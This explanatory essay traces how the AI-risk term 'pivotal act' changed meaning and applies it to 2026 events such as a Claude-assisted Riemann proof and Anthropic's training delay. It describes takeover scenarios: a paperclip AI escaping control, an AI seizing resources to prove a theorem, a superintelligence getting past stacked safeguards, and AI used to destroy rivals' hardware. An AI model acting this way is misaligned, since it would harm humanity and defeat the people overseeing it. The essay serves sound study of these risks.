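# What makes an AI action or an AI agent pivotal

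## What "pivotal" means in discussions of AI and how the meaning changed

In writing on AI risk, "pivotal" describes something that changes how humanity's long-term future turns out. Writers have applied the word to events, deliberate actions, abilities and AI systems. The people who coined the term narrowed its meaning in 2021, and others have since loosened it, mostly unintentionally. Two people who disagree over whether an AI would be "pivotal" may just be using different definitions.

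### Some background

An existential outcome is one that durably settles humanity's long-term future, such as extinction, a permanent loss of control over its own affairs, or a good future that is no longer under serious threat. Very few events bring one about. Even a war that kills tens of millions of people can leave the survivors with most of their options.

Writers on the subject usually compare events by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a secure good future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and nothing else can happen. If the good future has a 60% chance, the expected value of humanity's future is 60. An event that cut that chance to 5% would reduce the expected value to 5. Even if nobody had died yet, this would be an existential catastrophe, which is an event that destroys most of the expected value of humanity's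 future.

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions for the results it expects from them. People and companies are agents, and increasingly so are AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks. An AI agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The alignment problem is how to build a very capable AI that isn't misaligned. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It improves its own design, escapes human control and turns everything within reach into paperclips. This could happen without malice if the AI were competent enough to reach its goal and people were too weak to correct it.

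Opinions differ on how likely this is. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, are more pessimistic. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The idea of a pivotal event applies even at lower probabilities, because it only requires that an AI could settle humanity's future. If one could, it makes sense to ask which events would bring that about and which would prevent it.

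### The definition of 2015

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the original definition in 2015 for Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment that he helped set up. He used "pivotal" for events that "will make a large difference a billion years later", and was thinking mainly of the arrival of sufficiently advanced AI. He used the metaphor of a game that humanity can win or lose, in which a pivotal event upsets the board. The event may decide the game outright, drastically shift the odds, or change the conditions that will decide the game later.

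Yudkowsky counted both disasters and successes as pivotal. His list of pivotal events opened with an AI that does not share human values and takes over the universe. It also included several events he would have welcomed. One was enhancing human intelligence enough to make the best enhanced people qualitatively smarter than anyone alive. Another was uploading, which means running human minds as software, at speeds closer to an AI's. A third was preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, if only for a while. The list also included a scientific advance that leads to disaster, in which a complete scan of a human brain reveals the algorithms of the cortex and somebody quickly uses them to build a misaligned AI.

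Yudkowsky's counterexamples also clarify the scale he had in mind. He did not count curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, or unreliably adding five IQ points to people who are already very clever as pivotal. He also excluded proving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about how the prime numbers are distributed, because a proof does not solve the alignment problem. He called two cases borderline: a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120.

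Alignment researchers needed the term "pivotal" partly because some of them hoped to build a limited AI that does one valuable thing and very little else. Such a system might be much safer to build than an AI without those limits. It is easy to make something safe if it doesn't also have to be useful. Yudkowsky pointed out in Arbital's *Pivotal act* that Google Maps is perfectly safe in this respect, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither can rescue anybody. It is harder to find an accomplishment narrow enough to make the AI safer but still large enough to matter, and "pivotal" was the name for an accomplishment of that size.

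### The narrowing of November 2021

For some years hardly anyone used the term. Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, recalls hearing people discuss it only from 2020 (*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, 2022). The term spread quickly when MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. By then, the people using it mostly no longer counted disasters as pivotal. When they asked about pivotal acts, they usually wanted to know what could end the acute risk period, the time during which someone could build an AI that causes an existential catastrophe.

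Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, raised the mismatch on LessWrong in November 2021. Researchers kept asking how hard pivotal acts tend to be, or what the easiest one is, and he would give wildly different answers depending on whether ways of destroying the world counted. Destroying it seemed to him drastically easier than saving it. A misaligned AI needs only enough power to take over, whereas a rescue by AI needs comparable power and also an AI that reliably does what its operators intend. If destroying the world and saving it both count as pivotal acts, the easiest pivotal act is almost certainly a catastrophe, and that answer is useless to someone looking for a plan.

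Bensinger added that he rarely needed a word for the two together, but he lacked a short, unambiguous name for the good ones. Yudkowsky had offered "pivotal achievement", but Bensinger saw few people using it, and it still contained the word "pivotal". With Yudkowsky's agreement, Bensinger rewrote the Arbital page on 16 November 2021 to match existing usage.

| What the speaker means | Arbital's term before the change | Arbital's term since |
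|---|---|---|
| Settles a good outcome, or makes one much more likely | pivotal event, pivotal achievement | pivotal act |
| Settles a bad outcome, or makes one much more likely | pivotal event, pivotal catastrophe | existential catastrophe |
| Either of these | pivotal event | astronomically significant event |

The revision added the requirement that the difference be a good one, but it didn't change how large the difference must be. A pivotal act must still make a large difference a billion years later, and Arbital still excludes improvements as welcome as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a good outcome. Texts written before and after the revision therefore use "pivotal" for different sets of events, and a 2016 sentence about "pivotal" AI may well refer to the end of the world.

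### Why Yudkowsky guarded the term

Yudkowsky had also marked "pivotal" as a guarded term, a convention described on another Arbital page, *Guarded definition*. Someone who expects others to stretch a concept reserves a word for its narrow core, and everyone else should not stretch that word. The page calls doing so anyway "an unusually strong discourtesy". In its example, a researcher named Alice argues that shoppers are part of nature, so their choices in a supermarket are natural selection, and a programme in evolutionary biology should therefore fund her study of them. Another researcher, Bob, and his group respond by adopting a new term, "ecologically natural selection", for cases such as birds breeding in the wild. Alice would break the convention if she then claimed that the new term also covers supermarkets.

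As the example suggests, grant money was one of the pressures Yudkowsky had in mind. If a funder fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety", applicants will be tempted to propose papers they know they can finish, for instance on robotic trucks and unemployment. An applicant who is asked what this has to do with extinction can answer that unemployment slows growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each of these claims might be true, but unemployed truckers are one of a great many influences on world growth, and almost any project can claim *some* effect on the far future this way. Yudkowsky called this a bait and switch, because the applicant wins attention with the stakes of a paperclip disaster and then does ordinary research.

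Yudkowsky also gave the more technical example of an AI so tightly confined that it can only prove preselected theorems in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (the standard axioms of mathematics), while a machine checks each proof and then discards it. Nobody knows a way to save the world by learning that those particular theorems are provable. A defender of the project could correctly say that the device would advance mathematics and that alignment research uses mathematics, but the race to build advanced AI would go on as before. Yudkowsky added that if a reader thought of a use for the device that really was pivotal, MIRI would make it a research priority. His strict use of the term is therefore meant to exclude strained arguments, but it could still allow a surprising, direct one.

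He also conceded that guarding the word this way would be unnecessary if researchers could reliably estimate how much each project improves the odds, which he thought unlikely. The word therefore stands in for a calculation nobody can do.

### The quarrel over the definition

In a June 2022 post, Raemon asked people to keep to Arbital's definition of "pivotal act". Raemon thought most people had picked up the term from context without reading the Arbital page, and some were using it for anything that delays artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's) by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way to turn the extra time into a good outcome. For example, if a second plan is certain to succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then securing those six years is enough. Raemon agreed,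 but reported that the people stretching the term had no such second plan and that some were surprised to hear they needed one.

Another commenter rejected the idea of guarded terms, arguing that nobody can make a usage rude just by announcing that it is rude. That takes much wider social agreement, and hardly anyone outside a small circle had heard of guarded terms. The commenter also objected that the Arbital page listed synonyms, abbreviations and "deprecated" terms as though a long tradition lay behind them, and that it described what "AI alignment researchers" had come to mean by the word when this probably referred to half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The commenter stopped reading and decided to use "pivotal act" the way other people did. Someone replied that this was oversensitive. The term was in circulation only because Yudkowsky had thought the concept important, the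 replier argued, so refusing to find out what he meant by it seemed perverse. The replier added that Arbital had always been a half-finished site and that Yudkowsky had not written the page for a forum audience.

The objector seems right that a definition can't oblige strangers to use it, and the page's own history supports this. By 2021 the definition no longer matched usage, and Bensinger changed the definition to fit. It is still useful to learn the Arbital sense, because anyone who argues with people at MIRI while using a different sense will misunderstand them.

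A further criticism concerned the choice of words. "Pivotal" and "act" are ordinary English, and readers who meet them together assume that they already understand. One participant remarked that the phrase sounds like something a literature professor or a journalist might invent, and that it invites exaggeration. The same person suggested building jargon out of the definition itself, so that an action with a large benefit a billion years on would be a "gigayear benefit". Raemon liked a variant of this. Someone else recommended acronyms, since nobody has a prior idea of what an unfamiliar acronym stands for, and met the reply that acronyms soon become hard to tell apart. A sceptic thought every such scheme doomed and advised writers to spell out which meaning they intend. That advice is dull, but it's the only remedy in the thread that works for a word already in general use. (Some participants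 wanted to drop the concept altogether, on the ground that safety rarely comes from one heroic deed, which is a dispute about the world and not about the word.)

### The popular sense

The looser meaning now has a written definition of its own on AISafety.info, an interactive FAQ on existential risk from AI that Rob Miles started and that is meant for all audiences (*Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*). The site's *What are "pivotal acts"?* says the term typically refers to somebody using powerful AI to take a unilateral action meant to greatly reduce existential risk from AI, usually by slowing AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. Its example is using AI to systematically destroy important computing hardware.

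Johannes Mayer complained in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023) that many people hear the phrase "pivotal act" as some dystopian version of "deploy AGI to take over the world". The page *Pivotal act* on Issa Rice's wiki defines the term in a similar way, though it labels the definition a guess. Perhaps a pivotal act lets a single entity take over the world, or stops others from doing so or from reaching AGI, and perhaps destroying the world counts as well. The page's first example is to build self-replicating nanosystems and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips that run most AI. Somebody who learns the term from such a vivid example will naturally think of sabotage.

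AISafety.info compares the popular sense with Yudkowsky's, but parts of the comparison are doubtful. It includes powerful AI in both meanings, yet suggests that a human attack on a single AI lab might count in popular use. It also says that Yudkowsky insists on the use of powerful AI, although Arbital's list includes human intelligence enhancement separately from the things an AI would do. AISafety.info better explains the underlying hope that aligning an AI well enough for one limited task may be easier than solving alignment completely, and that the task could give people time to solve the rest. MIRI researchers often illustrate the level of power required with the hypothetical task of producing two strawberries that are identical down to the cell, then stopping. An AI that could do this reliably and without side effects could plausibly carry out a pivotal act.

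More fundamentally, the popular sense depends on an action's aim, while Arbital's depends on its effect. If a company sends its AI against rival data centres in order to save the world, that is a pivotal act in the popular sense even if the rivals rebuild within a year, but probably not by Arbital's standard. The popular sense also involves a lone actor working against others, which neither Arbital definition requires.

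Calling an AI "pivotal" because of the events it brings about therefore gives different results depending on the sense:

| What the AI does | 2015 sense | 2021 sense | Popular sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over the world in pursuit of goals nobody intended | pivotal | not pivotal | not pivotal |
| Uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they can work on alignment without hurry | pivotal | pivotal | arguable, since it doesn't stop anyone |
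| Wrecks rival projects' hardware on its owner's orders and gains two years that nobody has a plan for | not pivotal | not pivotal | pivotal |

Saying that a company "is building a pivotal AI" can therefore mean three different things. In the 2015 sense, it is a neutral statement about stakes. In the 2021 sense, it is close to praise. In the popular sense, it is an accusation that the company means to attack its competitors. Bensinger still found the broad idea useful for AI systems, since he expects the same technology to bring the power both to save the world and to destroy it, but he was content to call that technology AGI.

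## How large a change must be to count as pivotal

The Arbital definition requires a large difference a billion years from now but doesn't put a number on "large". Yudkowsky conveyed the size he had in mind with a metaphor about a deck of cards, a way of spotting weak arguments, and a list of sorted examples. These are enough to judge two events of November 2026, but they help less with changes that fall between trivial and enormous.

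### The deck of cards

On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a dealer turning over cards from a deck. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human). A red ace means a good outcome for humanity, and a black ace means a bad one. The dealer continues until an ace comes up or some other card permanently ends the deal.

Yudkowsky was answering people who said that companies will build voice assistants and not general AI, because voice assistants are what consumers want. In the metaphor, a voice assistant is another non-ace, like a program that plays superb chess or trades shares. The dealing continues after a company turns over any of these cards.

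If a shuffled deck holds *r* red aces and *b* black ones, the first ace to appear is red with probability *r*/(*r* + *b*). This probability doesn't depend on the number of other cards or the speed of the deal. Adding or removing non-aces changes how long everyone waits, but not how the game is likely to end. Yudkowsky accordingly excludes a card that makes the dealer 1% slower or faster.

He does count as pivotal a joker that permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace. It is astronomically significant, but it isn't necessarily good, because it rules out the red aces too. He also counts a card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red, even though humanity could still lose. But a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is, in his words, "highly desirable, but not pivotal", because it leaves people playing much the same game as before.

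### One input among many

The metaphor doesn't show which card a real project resembles. To work that out, Yudkowsky looked at how people argue for their projects. He noticed that strained arguments, like the one about unemployed truckers, often include a step where the project contributes to a large pool of good things that has many other inputs. A project that adds a little to such a pool deserves only a little of the credit for whatever the pool later makes possible.

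His main example of a project that passes is the uploading of fifty researchers. An AI follows instructions but is not allowed to model human minds in any detail. It can still build molecular machinery and understand a request for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed. Its operators use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so a century of work takes less than four days.

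The test starts with what would have happened without the uploads. The same fifty people would have been working at ordinary speed in an arms race with everybody else. The next step is to trace the direct effects, which here are that the researchers get decades or centuries to work on alignment and check their results. The last step is to judge how much this changes the final outcome. Yudkowsky thought it could plausibly make the difference, by itself, between an AI that achieves almost all possible value and one that achieves almost none. The researchers might still fail, but humanity's best strategy would be drastically different once the uploads were running.

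The uploads also contribute to a pool of work, since other people work on alignment too. They pass the test because fifty people at that speed put in as many working years as half a million people at normal speed. The test depends on how much of the pool one event supplies, so its result is only as reliable as the estimate of that share.

Here is how the main examples come out. Yudkowsky didn't explain his two borderline verdicts, so the reasons in those rows are inferences.

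| Event | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading researchers, or making the best enhanced humans far smarter than anyone alive | potential pivotal act | transforms the work on alignment |
| Nanotechnology that gives its operators a direct route to one of the other pivotal acts | potential pivotal act | the route is direct |
| Preventing all hostile superintelligences, even temporarily | potential pivotal act | keeps black aces from coming up |
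| A misaligned AI takes over the universe | existential catastrophe | a black ace |
| A brain scan quickly leads to a misaligned AI modelled on the brain | existential catastrophe | leads straight to a black ace |
| Robotic cars malfunction all at once and run over pedestrians | not significant | humanity buries its dead and moves on |
| Robotic cars put drivers out of work | not significant | one input into economic growth |
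| Curing cancer, or proving the Riemann hypothesis | not significant | the alignment problem remains |
| A world government closely monitors dangerous technologies | borderline | might stop the deal, or only slow it |
| Gene therapy brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 | borderline | helps a great many people, but not the cleverest |

The car malfunction could kill many people without any lasting effect on humanity's prospects, which shows that Yudkowsky isn't measuring how terrible an event is.

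### The Riemann hypothesis

One event on the list has now happened. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein reports that he ran all 175,187 files through Lean's core checker, then ran a second, independently written checker on everything the main theorems depend on, and that neither found an error.

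Yudkowsky's verdict on the proof still looks right. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and Williams notes that they had already written hundreds of papers and books on its consequences. The proof may contain valuable new ideas, but it is too long and rough for anyone to know yet. Any such ideas would add to the many other inputs that mathematics as a whole already had, including the 706 significant results OpenAI had released at once the month before.

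The world might also have gotten a proof without this one. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had shared a draft of a different proof with other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that by Masullo's own account the manuscript is far from ready and has several problems, so it may never yield a proof. The fifty uploads, by contrast, had no rival, even an unfinished one.

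Yudkowsky was nonetheless alarmed. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. He worried that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He wrote that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

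This is consistent with what he wrote in 2015. A canary's death warns miners about gas that was already there. Likewise, Claude had the same abilities the day before Alpöge's announcement as the day after, and the announcement changed only how much everybody else knew about them. In the deck analogy, the proof is a card other than an ace that gives the players reason to think an ace is close.

People can dispute how strong this reason is. Williams suggests that the talent behind the proof might not extend much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, in which case AI could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that powerful AI is coming soon but considers the order of events lucky, because if AI becomes superhuman at research before it can act broadly in the world, people may be able to use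 it to automate safety research. A commenter replied that this helps only if a robust solution to alignment exists for the AI to find. All three are arguing about what the AI might do next, not about whether the theorem itself matters.

However, the way someone obtains a proof can matter enormously. Williams recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. That would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI proved the hypothesis. "Not significant" therefore applies to having the proof, but not necessarily to what an AI does to get it.

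### Anthropic's six-week delay

Ten days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He also revealed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay's main aims were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

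The pause looks much smaller when measured by how long it delays dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by Eli Lifland, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that modelling, the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay is 14 to 21 times shorter than the six-week pause, partly because pretraining is only one input into progress and the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

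A delay of two or three days is close to Yudkowsky's card that slows the deal by 1%. If dangerous capabilities were a year away, such a delay would slow their arrival by less than 1%.

Other proposals would gain more time. Amodei suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to develop its successors, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated such waits with the AI Futures Project's model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of moving computing power away from research that makes AI more capable.

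| Measure | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
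| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | about a year to the point where AI improvement runs away | Larsen and Dean |

Larsen and Dean don't think even a year's slowdown would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei is more optimistic. In an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, he said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

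Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's planned slowdown far too small. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only sensible thing is to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

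These models measure time, but Anthropic's stated reasons for the pause were security and alignment. Six weeks of work on those could make the next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. Amodei also believes that good practices spread because rivals copy whatever helps a company recruit. Either effect could be worth more than three days. But six weeks of one company's security and alignment work is a small part of all such work, and its example is one of many influences on its rivals.

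Some people doubt that the pause set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another thought that a whistleblower would expose a deception on that scale. Even if Amodei's account is entirely true, the delay, though welcome, is nowhere near pivotal.

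### Eighty small steps

The threshold gives sensible answers in both cases, but it is odd. A rise from 10% to 90% is the same as eighty rises of one percentage point, each of which adds the same amount to the expected value of the future. Yet Yudkowsky calls the whole shift pivotal and excludes a one-point rise. He doesn't say where between one point and eighty the line falls, so it is unclear whether a twenty-point rise counts.

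The exclusion makes more sense as a way of dealing with claims that nobody can check, since it can't be about value. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at 15–25%, far below Irving's estimate. When informed people disagree by tens of percentage points, anyone can claim that a favourite project improves the odds by one point, and nobody can prove them wrong. Someone who claims eighty points has to describe a course of events large enough for others to examine. The rule excludes many true small claims along with the false ones, which is reasonable for someone looking for big opportunities that others have missed, as Yudkowsky was. He thought researchers tended to avoid the hardest and most important problems because those problems are frightening and may lead nowhere.

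It would be a poor rule for choosing between projects whose effects people can estimate. Suppose a project has a one-in-twenty chance of producing the full eighty-point shift and otherwise does nothing. Its expected gain is four points. If the same money would pay for five reliable one-point projects, they are the better buy, because together they gain five points. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's reasoning, since he compares projects by what additional effort on them would achieve. He wanted to search for pivotal acts first because he expected them to offer the best returns, which is an empirical guess that could be wrong.

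### The dispute over having a threshold at all

In the June 2022 discussion of Raemon's post, one of the commenters who wanted to drop the concept argued that it puts an artificial break in a continuous range of actions, encourages people to dream up heroic deeds, and replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. The commenter also complained that one sharp division leads to others. Once people separate "strong" AI systems, which can carry out pivotal acts, from "weak" ones, which can't, they start sorting safety tools into those that work on strong systems and those that don't, and soon they treat hardly anything as a matter of degree.

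The commenter's model of good safety work was a nuclear power plant, where engineers intervene at many points and add layers of defence so that one failure doesn't spread into others. The commenter claimed that most safety comes from this kind of work rather than from a single heroic intervention, but granted that heroism sometimes works, and that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everyone and shutting the reactor down properly.

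Layers of small safeguards can add up to a large change. Suppose the chance of disaster is 90%, and each new safeguard independently prevents one in twenty of the disasters that would still have happened. The first safeguard raises the chance of a good outcome by 4.5 percentage points, and each later one raises it by slightly less than the one before. After forty-three safeguards, the chance of a good outcome has risen from 10% to just over 90%, though no single safeguard made a large difference.

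A defender of the concept replied that such analogies are too general. The defender argued that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a wonderful future without major, deliberate action, including the use of some new technology to stop dangerous systems from spreading. The original commenter had challenged readers to name a single pivotal act from the past three billion years, but the defender thought this proved little, since AGI is a new kind of event and need not be gradual even if past changes were. The defender also thought people had mostly been avoiding making real plans and facing their downsides, and that talking about specific acts forces them to do both.

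The commenter answered that the defender had conflated two claims. The commenter found it plausible that a smooth path to safety won't happen without serious effort, but much less plausible that no such path exists. Commercial incentives might even lead developers down one, because better-aligned systems often work and sell better, although the commenter didn't claim that these incentives would be enough.

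The disagreement depends largely on whether safeguards fail independently. A misaligned superintelligence might look for ways around its safeguards, which a reactor doesn't do. The commenter who replied to Snider suspects that the only kind of alignment available will fail the first time a superintelligence strongly wants it to. If a superintelligence could get past all forty-three safeguards by the same means, the chance of disaster would stay close to 90%, and adding a forty-fourth would hardly help. The power plant comparison applies better to AI systems that are too weak to defeat several safeguards at once, and to ordinary mistakes by the people who run them.

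Another participant took a position between the two, arguing that people who dislike the concept should stop using it rather than water it down, but that it does capture the important point that humanity has to get out of the acute risk period somehow. Many plans that sound helpful wouldn't achieve that, this participant said, even if people carried out all of them together. The original commenter still denied that small changes generally fail to add up, but agreed that it is worth asking what safe outcome a plan is supposed to reach. That question is the most useful part of the threshold, and it applies equally to a single dramatic act and to a plan of eighty small steps.

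## Measuring the change in the expected value of the future

The card deck doesn't quantify "large". Philosophers at Oxford have come closer to doing so, at first for disasters. They defined an existential catastrophe by comparing the expected value of humanity's future with and without the event. They also defined a good counterpart, the existential eucatastrophe, which is the closest formal concept to a pivotal act. Their papers don't discuss pivotal acts, so applying the definitions to them extends the original work, and the definitions fit only partly.

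### From extinction to expected value

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) starts from the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the end of humanity's descendants. It gives the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the loss came with the takeover, because after that something was bound to kill everyone eventually, but under the simple definition the catastrophe is the eruption.

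Nick Bostrom's better-known definition handles this case, since it also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore change the example so that people have a slight chance of escape. If the takeover no longer counts as a catastrophe, the term excludes the kind of event that people want to prevent. But if it does count and humanity later escapes, there has been a catastrophe without the permanent loss that the definition requires.

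Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a secure good future is worth 100, extinction and life under a regime that has taken over are both worth 0, and the expected value of the future before the takeover is 80. A takeover that leaves a 1% chance of escape to a secure good future reduces the expected value to 1. If the escape route later closes, the expected value falls to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count both events as existential catastrophes, because each removes most of the value that was left. But the first event removes 79 points and the second only one, so measuring by fractions can give a huge loss and a tiny one the same label.

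In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers whether a more careful definition of "potential" could serve this purpose, finds that the sensible reading is just expected value, and recommends saying so directly. Potential could be defined as the value of the best future still possible, but hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. Defining potential as how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy would miss why a permanent dictatorship is frightening, which is that nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy under one.

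### Helping someone cross the road

Measuring the value an event actually destroys, without using probabilities, would be simpler, but it would count some ordinary acts as existential catastrophes. Greaves imagines helping somebody across a road. The small disturbance changes which people are later born, and a century later one result is a permanent totalitarian takeover.

Greaves finds this a little strange but not absurd. It wouldn't commit anyone to spending a fortune on preventing such kindnesses, because nobody could have foreseen the effect, and refusing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster. Greaves rejects a general rule that would exclude the kindness because it merely caused a catastrophe and nothing terrible happened at the kerb. Most of what is lost in an early extinction also lies outside the event, in the millions of years that would have followed, so the rule would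 exclude the standard examples too. A more natural requirement is that the loss be reasonably predictable, which leads easily to expected value.

The case is also a problem for Arbital's definition of a pivotal act. Read literally, "will make a large difference a billion years later" refers to actual results, and some forgotten kindness in the Bronze Age may well have made such a difference for the better. Yudkowsky must have been judging acts by their prospects, because he called the uploading of fifty researchers pivotal while allowing that they might fail. Anyone searching for pivotal acts in advance also has to judge them by their prospects.

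### Greaves's inequality

"Loses a large fraction of expected value" still leaves several things open, including whose probabilities to use and what the fraction is a fraction of. Greaves settles them with an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if and only if

E[V, *p*] − E[V, *p*ᶜ] > α × (E[V, *p*] − E[V, *p*ˣ])

The symbols mean the following:

- V is the value of a complete course of history.
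- *p* is the set of probabilities that a particular evaluator's evidence supports at a particular time.
- E[V, *p*] is the expected value of the future according to those probabilities.
- *p*ᶜ is what the probabilities become on the supposition that C happens.
- X is the event of humanity going extinct immediately but painlessly, and *p*ˣ is what the probabilities become on that supposition.
- α is a fraction below 1 that makes "large" precise.

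The left side is the drop in expected value if C happens, and the right side is α times the drop if humanity goes extinct at once. An existential catastrophe is therefore an event at least roughly as bad as extinction, with α setting how close to that it must come. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts that α is somewhat arbitrary, because the everyday idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

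The formula includes extinction because "half the value of the future" has no meaning until we define zero value, just as 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C because the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as the value that immediate extinction would remove. This definition also excludes goods unrelated to humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens that humans never meet.

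If extinction is worth 0 and a secure good future is worth 100, a fall in the chance of a good future from 60% to 5% removes 55 of 60 points of expected value, or 92%. That is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. A fall from 90% to 10%, the reverse of the shift that Yudkowsky calls pivotal, removes 80 of 90 points, or 89%, so it is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

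Greaves's preferred wording also requires the loss to be permanent. This excludes an unrealistic case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could be as great a loss as extinction, but it would end, while the disasters that people in this field worry about lower the value of the whole future. Arbital's phrase "a billion years later" similarly keeps an act from counting as pivotal if its benefit is enormous but brief.

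### Learning of a catastrophe and causing one

The result depends heavily on how *p* becomes *p*ᶜ. The evaluator has to suppose that C happens rather than wait to observe it, because if C is human extinction, no evaluator will be left to update. There are two main ways of supposing that C happens.

The familiar way to measure the change is to condition on C, which means treating C as news and working out what else is then likely to be true. Greaves uses a case she calls Secret lock-in to show what goes wrong with this method. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everybody. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. Greaves then considers a further event, D, in which the rest of humanity finds out.

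Suppose the future is worth 10 if the regime is permanent and 100 if it isn't, and people give permanence a 20% chance. The expected value is then 82. Conditioning on D makes permanence almost certain, so the expected value falls to about 10. That is a loss of about 88%, so D counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50%. But the dictators caused this loss when they took over, and the discovery only made it known.

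The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this problem with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but the first toss doesn't influence the second. Conditional probabilities reflect this kind of evidence whether or not one event influences the other.

Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which is a way of supposing that C happens while holding fixed everything C wouldn't affect. Imaging moves the probability of each possible world without C to worlds with C, in proportion to the chance that each would come about if C occurred. In Secret lock-in, it moves the probability of a world with a permanent regime and no discovery to worlds with a permanent regime and a discovery. It moves the probability of a world with a fragile regime to worlds where the regime is still fragile but people have come across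 misleading evidence that it isn't. The chance of permanence stays at 20% and the expected value at 82, so D is not a catastrophe. Imaging on the lock-in itself, by contrast, cuts the expected value to 10.

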